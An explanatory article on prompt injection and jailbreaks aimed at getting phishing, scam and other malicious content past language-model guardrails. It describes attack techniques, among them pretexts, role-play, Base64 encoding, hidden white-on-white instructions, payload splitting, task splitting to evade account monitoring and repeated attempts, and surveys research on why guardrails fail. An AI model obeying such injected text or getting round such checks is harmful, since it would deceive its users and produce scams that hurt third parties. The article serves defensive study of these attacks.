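# Prompt injection against the guardrails of language models, and the malicious content attackers obtain

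## How assistants, their guardrails and prompt injection work

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker supplies input that makes the model depart from the rules its developer set or the task its user gave it. The attacker may be the user, typing into the chat window, or a stranger who has left instructions in an email or on a web page that somebody else's assistant will read.

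Some attackers want private data or an unauthorised payment, while others want malicious content, which is text, code or images made to deceive or harm. Examples include phishing messages (emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money), scam scripts, malware and covert propaganda. An assistant that can write a polite payment reminder for a real company can write one just as well for a fake company, so the firms that run assistants add guardrails. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a deployed model from producing prohibited content. The firm may train it into the model or place it around the model.

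### What the model receives

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Anything the model should take into account has to be in that sequence.

When someone asks an assistant a question, the software around the model puts together one long input. It begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. A furniture shop's system prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about orders. The earlier turns of the conversation and the user's new message come next. The input also includes any text the assistant has found by searching the web or opening a file, and the output of any tool it has run, such as a calendar lookup. Respan (2026), a company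 that sells security testing for these systems, lists the same parts and describes them as tokens on one stream, with "no enforced trust boundary between them".

Special markers show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and model makers train their models to give the developer's text more weight than text from a web page. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and no mechanism guarantees that the model will apply the weighting it learned in training every time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C writes that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". An engineer can keep commands and data apart in a database engine, but a language model processes all of its input in the same way.

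### Four layers of guardrail

Trained refusal is the layer closest to the model. Once a model has learned to predict text, its maker trains it further to decline requests that are harmful or break the maker's policies. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of thirty-six studies and incidents, compares the result to a privilege boundary in ordinary computing: "The model can perform certain tasks but will not." The model still contains the knowledge needed to write a scam letter, for example. Trained refusal can draw on everything in the current conversation but on almost nothing outside it. The model cannot check whether a person who claims to be a nurse is one, and it has no access to what that person asked yesterday unless the software has copied yesterday's conversation into today's input.

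The next guardrail is the set of rules in the system prompt. A business that builds a product on another company's model can write these in an afternoon and make them far more specific than anything the model's maker would train in. For example, a bank can forbid investment advice, and a children's publisher can forbid swearing. The model reads the rules along with everything else in its context, so it can apply them to the same text as its trained refusal. But they work only as far as the model's training leads it to follow them. The developer also has to write them before the conversation starts, without knowing what a user will type or what a retrieved document will contain.

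A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as prohibited. Depending on how the developer has connected it, an input classifier may receive only the user's latest message, the whole conversation, or retrieved documents as well. An output classifier receives the answer either before the user does or while the answer is still appearing. If it reads only the answer, it can't be influenced by any story the user told to get it, and that story doesn't matter if the answer is working malware. But deceptive text is harder to detect without context, because a good fake bank notice looks like a real one and the harm lies in who sends it and to whom. Giving the classifier the full conversation supplies that context but also exposes it to the attacker's words.

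The last layer is monitoring accounts and banning those that break the rules. The company can look across many conversations and use information that never enters the token sequence, such as how many requests an account makes, at what hours, and whether a dozen other accounts are sending nearly the same ones. Monitoring is the layer best placed to catch task splitting, in which an attacker divides a malicious job into parts that each look harmless. For example, requests for a friendly email template, a list of common billing complaints and a web form that collects card numbers may each pass every other check. However, by the time somebody closes the account, the attacker usually already has the content. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several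 tries and the failed ones can reveal the attack early.

Any of these layers can mistakenly act against innocent people, and setting one too strictly leads to over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests. The full set of layers exists only where a company runs the model for its customers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where no company can close their account or require a classifier.

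### The user as attacker

Suppose a school buys a homework assistant. Its system prompt instructs the model to give hints but never a full solution. A pupil claims to be the maths teacher and says he needs worked answers for a marking key, and the model writes them out.

This is direct injection, in which the attacker is the user typing the prompt. The pupil's story is a pretext, a false account of identity, ownership or purpose that makes a prohibited request look legitimate. The victim is the school, which paid for a tutor but got a service that hands out answers. The rule in the system prompt should have stopped this, because nothing else in the system, including trained refusal, treats solved equations as a problem. The rule should have allowed no exceptions for people who say they are teachers, and the product should have given real teachers a different kind of account, because conversation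 alone can't establish who is a teacher.

A user may instead want harmful content. For example, someone might tell a general-purpose assistant that she runs security training for a company's staff and needs a realistic phishing email. If the story is false, this is still direct injection by pretext, but it targets the safety guardrails. That makes it a jailbreak, a direct injection meant to get content the model should refuse. The victims are also different, since they are the people who will open the email and may never have used the assistant. Trained refusal should act first, followed by an output classifier, and account monitoring should flag her account if she comes back for four hundred versions addressed to one bank's customers.

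The case is hard because companies test their staff with fake phishing emails, and an honest security trainer may ask for one in exactly the same words. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that its wording fits both a legitimate and a harmful purpose. The first three layers can only infer the purpose from the wording and any context in the conversation.

Pretexts are one of several types of technique. Brodt and colleagues trace how jailbreaks developed. Early ones were crude commands to disregard previous instructions. Attackers then turned to role-play, asking the model to play a character supposedly exempt from the rules. In 2023, researchers used automated search to find strings of characters that worked on more than one model. Later attackers disguised requests in unusual formats or led the model towards the forbidden content over many turns, so that no single message stood out. Brodt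 and colleagues note that any given trick becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters, but the general weakness persists.

### The outsider as attacker

An office manager asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure about chairs. The file contains an instruction, in white letters on a white page, for any AI summarising the document to add that this supplier offers the best warranty in the industry. The assistant includes that claim in its summary.

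Here the attacker is whoever put the line in the brochure. That person has no account on the assistant and no contact with it. The victims are the office manager, who mistakes the line for the assistant's own reading of the file, and any colleague she sends the summary to. This is indirect injection, in which an outsider hides a prompt injection in an email, web page or file that the assistant reads for an innocent user. David C gives a similar case of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's scoring system to approve the candidate for interview.

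Brodt and colleagues date indirect injection to 2023 and describe it as a reversal of the earlier threat, because the user becomes the victim instead of the attacker. They add that a direct injection affects only the conversation in which someone types it, whereas one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it, with no further work by the attacker. Besides white-on-white text, attackers can hide instructions in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen but still reach the model. They have also put instructions into images and audio for models that accept them.

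The guardrails work differently against this route. Trained refusal does little, because adding a sentence about a warranty is an ordinary task for a model. Brodt and colleagues note that when injected instructions ask for something the model would do anyway, the attacker may only need to get them into the input. The maker's training, a rule in the system prompt, or both should teach the model to treat a retrieved document as material to work on rather than as instructions to follow. An input classifier can help if the developer applies it to incoming documents and has it look for text addressed to an AI. Account monitoring is useful against the determined scammer, but here it identifies the wrong person. The logs show an office manager with a brochure, and banning her would not stop the supplier.

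Security engineers often also recommend using ordinary code to limit what the assistant can do. David C mainly recommends this approach. If an assistant that reads strangers' emails has no power to send money, no email can make it send money. This is sound advice for preventing harmful actions, but it does less to prevent harmful text. A summariser with no tools can still write a false sentence, and a propagandist or fraudster may need only that sentence in a summary people trust.

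To make an assistant write something it is trained to refuse, such as a threatening message in the user's name, an outsider must first get hidden text to the model and have it treated as an instruction, then overcome the trained refusal. Brodt and colleagues treat these as separate steps of an attack and call them "initial access" and "privilege escalation", terms borrowed from the study of conventional malware. Both steps may happen at once, because a hidden instruction can include a jailbreak.

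### Where the idea came from

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety company, found that text supplied by a user could override the instructions given to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI privately and called it "command injection". The same month the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether one could mount "a prompt-injection attack" on services built around GPT-3, which seems to be the first use of the phrase.

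Prompt injection gained public attention in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to write "Haha pwned!!" instead of translating properly, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a long warning to the request, saying that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them. GPT-3 still wrote "Haha pwned!!"

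A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, apparently without knowing of the earlier tweet, and this time the name caught on. He took it from SQL injection, a flaw every web developer learns about. A website with this flaw pastes whatever a visitor types into a command for its database, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Willison saw that people building on GPT-3 were doing the same thing by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text and sending the result as one string.

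The comparison also suggested a fix, because databases can accept commands and visitors' data through separate channels. Willison hoped that language models might one day do the same. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already took instructions and input separately but was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models available then.

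The first public victim of prompt injection was a recruitment startup. On 15 September 2022 it released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to anyone who mentioned remote work. People got the bot to reveal its instructions, and one of them got it to announce that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The threat was obviously a joke, but a stranger had composed it and the company's account had published it, which is the basic pattern of the more serious cases.

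### The quarrel over words

Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking, which he considers a different thing. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records the distinction. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. On this view, an attack that doesn't join trusted and untrusted text is not prompt injection.

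Others have adopted that position. Schulhoff (2024) explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until an argument on X changed his mind. In another version of the post, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he explains that the argument began when Goodside showed an attack with invisible text and someone asked whether it counted as prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also calls jailbreaking and prompt injection "two distinct techniques", but notes that attackers can use either to help with the other.

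The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose ranked lists of security risks many companies use as a checklist, takes the opposite view. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Despite using the terms differently, LLM01:2025 shares much of Willison's point, because it gives different remedies for the two. Developers can reduce prompt injection through the system prompt and careful handling of input, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

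OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August 2026, and according to Respan the new edition still classes jailbreaking as direct injection. It defines prompt injection very broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the definition covers any input, from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Prompt injection kept first place, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting it so hard that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon, and the count alone does not show which explanation is correct.

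The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved towards the narrower usage. In a note titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, after the NIST report it discusses, Willison objected that an earlier edition of the report misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. NIST's online glossary draws on the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Its entry, *prompt injection*, is close to Willison's own wording and defines the term as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. Cisco's summary of the 2025 taxonomy uses the broader phrase "direct prompting attacks" for cases where users get past a model's defences to obtain harmful output.

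Willison's distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it is harder to apply to the misuse of commercial assistants. Nearly all of these put a system prompt before the conversation, so users' messages are joined to a developer's text. A jailbreak of such an assistant therefore also meets the joining test for prompt injection, and only the attacker's target distinguishes the two. Research papers and company reports also use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" in both senses, sometimes for the same attack.

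From here on, "prompt injection" means any input that makes a model depart from the rules or instructions its developer or user set, whether the user types it or an outsider hides it. A "jailbreak" is a direct injection aimed at the safety guardrails. The pupil in the marking key example used a direct injection but not a jailbreak, while the false security trainer used a jailbreak. The chair supplier's hidden line is an indirect injection, and it contains no request that a safety guardrail would forbid.

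## Theoretical arguments for why guardrails fail

An assistant's developer trains one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in this training, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Weaknesses in trained refusal

Competing objectives arise when a prompt puts a model's safety training in conflict with the rest of its training. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions and for writing text that would be out of place in its training data. An attacker can exploit both penalties by asking the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model writes the phrase because it is harmless, then continues with the forbidden answer because people rarely refuse right after agreeing enthusiastically.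 When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting to test its effect, GPT-4 stopped complying.

A pretext can work the same way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes phrases such as "for educational purposes" as competing objectives, because they strengthen the pull towards helpfulness and so weaken the safety constraint. The attacker who posed as a security trainer to request a phishing email relied on this effect.

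Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. This happens because the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, while its safety training uses far fewer examples. The clearest case in *Jailbroken* was Base64, a way of writing any text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Large models had learned to read it, and they answered requests in Base64 that they refused in English. Ciphers, unusual output formats and translation can exploit similar gaps. The compound attacks in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* supported the idea that techniques a model resists one at a time can work in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

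Wei and colleagues tried attacks of both kinds on models that included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 in a set adapted from the companies' own safety testing. The companies have long since replaced those models, and the test counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Wei and colleagues' more lasting claim is that bigger models will not solve the problem, because a larger model has the same conflict between objectives and may have more abilities for safety training to cover. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself. A company can close a gap such as Base64 by adding training examples, but only after somebody has thought of it. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because a model with no tendency to be helpful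 would refuse too much to be worth using.

The cheerful opening also works for a more mechanical reason. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training. They measured how far the training had shifted each model's next-token probabilities at each position in a harmful answer, and found that most of the shift was in the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

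Without safety training, the same Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1%, which made the model look nearly as safe as a safety-trained one. When they instead gave safety-trained models the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer.

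Models learn to rely on an opening refusal because little in their training rewards them for stopping a harmful answer partway through. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin to explain a burglary and then refuse. Later training scores the model's own answers, but once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the partly harmful answers from which it could learn to recover.

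Shallow refusal results from how developers have trained models, but they can reduce it by training models differently. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppresses unsafe text well into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

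### Instructions and data in one sequence

Deeper refusal would not have helped with the chair supplier's brochure, because the instruction in it was harmless. The model should only have summarised the document, but it followed the instruction.

Databases prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which a visitor's text can only fill gaps in a fixed command and the engine never runs it. David C warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because language models have no equivalent fix and may never get one.

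David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

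Brodt and colleagues add that, unlike a database engine, a language model may give different results for the same input. A developer can confirm a fix for SQL injection with a test, but a model that ignores an injected instruction on one run may follow it on the next.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found a way to measure the problem. They treat a model g as taking two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a probe x, which is a short unrelated instruction, to one input or the other. The separation score is the average, over many examples, of

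D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much the model's likely answers differ between the two cases. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero, because moving the probe would change nothing.

Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues use a proxy based on probes. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. They take the cases in which the expected word appears when the probe is among the instructions, and calculate the share of those cases in which it does not appear when the probe is in the data.

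One study tested nine models on 9,160 examples containing stray instructions. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, meaning it carried out roughly four in five of them. The small model Gemma-2B had the best score, 73.2%, and larger or newer models tended to do worse than others in the same family. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped to write the dataset, and it still carried out hundreds of stray instructions. Further training raised the average score of the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also reduced how often they followed instructions they should have followed, from an average of 67.8% to 50.0%.

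These scores describe models from 2024 and earlier. The scoring treats the user's message as data, which penalizes models trained to answer users. Because the probes were harmless questions, the scores show a tendency to follow stray instructions, not how often attackers would succeed.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied models' internal activity to find out why prompt injection works. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the different tags that mark text as the user's, a tool's or the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave the model a conversation in which all the text carried the user's tag. The classifier still gave the parts written in the style of the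 model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The model's internal signal for who was speaking depended more on the style of the text than on its tag.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that acts through tools) leak private data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In another test, rewording the injected text to remove the imitated style but keep its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style itself makes the attacks work.

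A 2026 proof goes further and rules out a complete fix within the usual design. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, require that two inputs with the same meaning always lead to the same decision about refusing a request or using a tool. They then consider how well anything could tell trusted text from untrusted text using the model's internal representations. The lowest possible error rate is

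½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since the word "the" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it. But for the later stages, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. A model that learned to keep the two kinds of text fully apart would escape the theorem. So would a system with separate encoders for each, or one in which an outside program authorises every action. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model's architecture.

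Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows none of the instructions in it. Separation also doesn't stop jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, and a request for a phishing email arrives where the model should look for instructions.

### Proofs about filters

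If the model itself is unreliable, a company can put a filter around it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a filter can judge every piece of text correctly and still let an attacker assemble forbidden content from permitted pieces. Their example is spyware that arrives by email. The attacker makes three requests in separate conversations. One is for a sample email in which a company asks the recipient to download an attached file, and the other two are for short pieces of code that are generally harmless alone. The attacker then combines the answers. They write the forbidden result as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted part and S is the plan for combining the parts.

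This is task splitting in its most general form, and it assumes that the attacker already has the plan and knows which parts to request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument becomes empty at the extreme. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who knows their order doesn't need the model. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on how much work the attacker saves by getting the parts from the model. A criminal who can design malware but writes code slowly saves a good deal, while a novice who doesn't know which parts to request saves little unless the model also explains the plan, which Glukhov and colleagues think is possible.

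The argument also assumes that the filter checks each conversation separately. A provider can compare conversations by monitoring accounts, but an attacker may split the work across several accounts or several companies' assistants. Only records of misuse can show how often attackers do this.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a user may hold a secret key for decoding a model's answers, a filter that receives only those answers must either block them all or pass them all. This is because any innocent-looking answer could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. The proof assumes that the model can apply the code accurately, and it does not cover a filter that also receives the user's instructions for encoding.

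Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that screen prompts and have less computing time than the model they guard. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is slow to solve but quick to create. The solver has to square a number many times in succession, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The puzzle's creator knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to compute the answer quickly.

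An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt, by substituting them for the random choices that a text-generating program makes as it picks each word. A specially constructed model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

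The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot access its internal workings. The assumption about speed fits commercial products, because a company that screens every message wants a cheap filter. However, the theorem shows only that there are models no fast filter can protect, not that any model on sale is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior". An ordinary assistant does not search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and if the attacker included the decoding steps in the prompt, the filter would receive them too.

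They reply that contrived flaws in cryptography have turned into real ones before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. A milder version of the same gap needs no special construction, because a large model may be able to read an encoding that a small filter cannot. A company can narrow that gap with a stronger filter or by inspecting the model's internal activity, neither of which the theorem covers.

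Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that screen answers, even filters with more computing time than the model. The harm in that proof depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer, so the proof has little bearing on a phishing email, which has to work on a person who simply reads it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) examines how generally such proofs apply, using a model that can produce any finite string of text. The report proves that a filter that never makes a mistake exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether that output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a harmful action, so every filter meant to block exactly the programs that do is wrong about infinitely many outputs.

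The theorem does not apply to real products, because they cap the length of their answers. A cap makes the number of possible answers finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although no general method can build one for every cap. Even infinitely many errors may be extremely rare in use, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum on the average error rate. Their version for text that leads its recipient to do harm applies to a recipient that carries out instructions exactly and without limit, like a computer, and they write that it "is not a theorem about persuasion."

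*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar limit for wrappers, the defences placed around a model. No continuous wrapper that preserves the model's usefulness can remove every failure. Continuous means, roughly, that a tiny change to the prompt produces only a tiny change in what the wrapper does. A classifier that blocks everything scoring above a threshold switches abruptly from allowing to blocking at that threshold, so the condition probably does not fit the filters companies use.

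### Identical text, different intent

A much simpler argument is more damaging to guardrails against deceptive writing. Suppose a bank asks an assistant for a notice telling customers that it has updated its security checks and they should log in to confirm their details. A fraudster posing as the bank asks for the same notice. The two notices can match word for word, so a filter that receives only the notice must treat both alike, however good it is, because the intent isn't in the text. The argument holds even for short texts and for filters with unlimited computing time, and it doesn't assume an unusual model.

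A filter's designers can still choose which mistake it makes. If one in 200 requests for such a notice comes from a fraudster, blocking the notice turns away 199 honest customers for every fraudster it stops, while allowing it serves all the fraudsters. Only information from outside the notice, such as proof that the account belongs to the bank, can improve this trade-off.

A request often contains more evidence of malicious intent than the finished text. A fraudster might ask for a web address that imitates a bank's, or for wording that will get past spam filters, and a guardrail can use those details to refuse. But the fraudster can leave them out of the request and add them later, or supply a pretext that makes the request look the same as an honest one. In Glukhov and colleagues' spyware example, the sample company email would pass any sensible policy.

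The argument is weaker for content with no common honest use. Few people have a legitimate use for working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, so a company can refuse to write it without turning away many honest users. But refusing to write the plainest notices may achieve very little even when the person asking is a fraudster, because they could copy a genuine notice from an inbox.

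### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs only a small chance of success each time. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a guardrail, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% would reduce the chance over 300 attempts to 26%, but 3,000 attempts would bring it back to about 95%.

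Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this pattern against records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. It held for each prompt individually, but the average across all prompts rose more slowly because some prompts had a far smaller chance of success than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, but after 300 attempts at each request, only about half the requests will have succeeded. Applying the formula to a benchmark's average can therefore greatly overestimate how many requests will succeed after repeated attempts.

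Attempts at a single request may not be independent either. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, distinguishes between rewording a request and sending the same wording again. In Biroli's model, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

e^(−α − η/T)

(with a ceiling of 1), where α is the model's basic resistance to the request, η is an extra barrier that depends on the wording, and T is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. A new wording gets a new η, while a repeat of the old wording keeps the same η. In an extreme case, one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Trying 300 different wordings would give the attacker a 95% chance of success, but repeating one wording 300 times would give only a 1% chance.

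Biroli fitted this statistical model to attacks on five open-weight language models, using up to 100 variations of each request, and it predicted the results for 10,000 variations. The work also challenges earlier findings that success follows a clean power law, a fixed mathematical relationship between the number of attempts and the success rate. Most of the variations were small random changes to the language model's internal input, which customers of commercial assistants cannot make. The statistical model also leaves out attackers who learn from each refusal, whose p should rise with further attempts.

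Other features of real products make repeated attempts less useful. If a developer sets the model to always choose the most likely token, repeating a prompt will usually produce the same answer. Failed attempts can also attract attention, which is why David C recommends watching for them. If a company closed an account after ten refusals, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would have just under a 10% chance of success with each account, and would need about 30 accounts to make 300 attempts. The cost of the attack would then depend largely on the price of a new account, which the formula does not include.

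Amer and colleagues express the harm in similar terms. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is now the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. They assume all three quantities rather than derive them. No theorem here gives a value for p either, so researchers have to measure how often attackers succeed and how much harm they cause.

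## Controlled tests of whether models will write malicious content

The simplest way to test whether a model will write a scam is to ask it for one many times, in many ways, and count how often it complies. Researchers have done this since early 2023. Their success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how they designed their tests.

### An early test on OpenAI's models

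Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, started from an analogy between instruction-following models and computer programs. Like a program, a model that follows instructions well can store text under a name, join two pieces of text, carry out steps in order, and choose a step depending on a condition. The researchers reasoned that if models behave like programs, the tricks that get malicious software past security tools might also get malicious requests past a company's filters.

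Researchers adapted three tricks for getting past guardrails to test whether models will write malicious content. Obfuscation replaces the words a filter looks for with misspellings or synonyms. Payload splitting breaks a request into fragments that the model puts back together. Virtualisation sets up a fictional scenario over several messages and places the request inside it.

Kang and colleagues tested each technique on 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, other scams and fake product endorsements. OpenAI's defences were a filter on prompts, a filter on answers, and a model trained to give useless replies to malicious requests. An attack counted as a success if it triggered none of them. Obfuscation and virtualisation succeeded in every scenario. Payload splitting succeeded in 92% of the scenarios where OpenAI's defences had stopped the plain request.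 No prompt took more than nine attempts to write.

However, plain requests for scams and fake endorsements also succeeded every time, as did 60% of plain requests for phishing. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered the scams and endorsements malicious. The 100% success rate for those two categories shows that there was no guardrail to break.

They then asked people to rate scam emails on a five-point scale. Each of five models wrote 50 opening emails, and then a reply to a sceptical answer the researchers had written. ChatGPT's opening emails averaged 4.42 for convincingness, while those of GPT2-XL, a much older model, averaged 1.94. ChatGPT scored 4.26 for personalisation when the scam had to suit someone of a given age and gender with a particular problem, such as medical debt.

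Kang and colleagues estimated that a machine-written email costs $0.0064 to $0.016 and a human-written one about $0.10. They based the human figure on the cost of a phone call, taking the lowest call-centre wage in a 2007 survey, adjusting it for inflation to $1.80 an hour, and multiplying it by a typical call length of three minutes and twenty seconds. The lower machine figure used OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, which implies an email of about 320 tokens. The upper figure used a public guess of $0.0003 per token, but at that rate a 320-token email would cost nearly $0.10, about as much as the human one, so the lower figure is safer. Neither machine figure includes the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts.

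Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) write in *GuardPhish* that *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, a 2024 study by Roy, Thota and colleagues, gave the first systematic evidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could produce working phishing emails and fake websites without adversarial prompting.

After Kang and colleagues reported their prompts to OpenAI in January 2023, the company blocked many of them, although modified versions still worked when they published their paper. Usage policies have since come to cover scams. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of five companies and found that all five prohibited deception and non-violent crime. Models' cost advantage over people has also grown. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) ran 1,200 complete scam conversations for at most $18, with a model playing both the scammer and the victim.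 That is at most 1.5 cents per conversation, about the same as Kang and colleagues' upper estimate for one email.

### How testers arrive at a success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. To calculate one, a tester has to choose the requests, how many times and in what ways to make them, and a person or program to judge the answers. Each choice can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

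*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* describes how Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 consumer AI products by hand in late 2024. For each harmful goal, the team used six techniques that need only one message and two that need a conversation. It wrote five prompts per technique and tried each prompt five times on each product. The success rate for each goal is therefore based on 17 × 6 × 25 = 2,550 attempts for the single-message techniques and 17 × 2 × 25 = 850 for the conversational ones.

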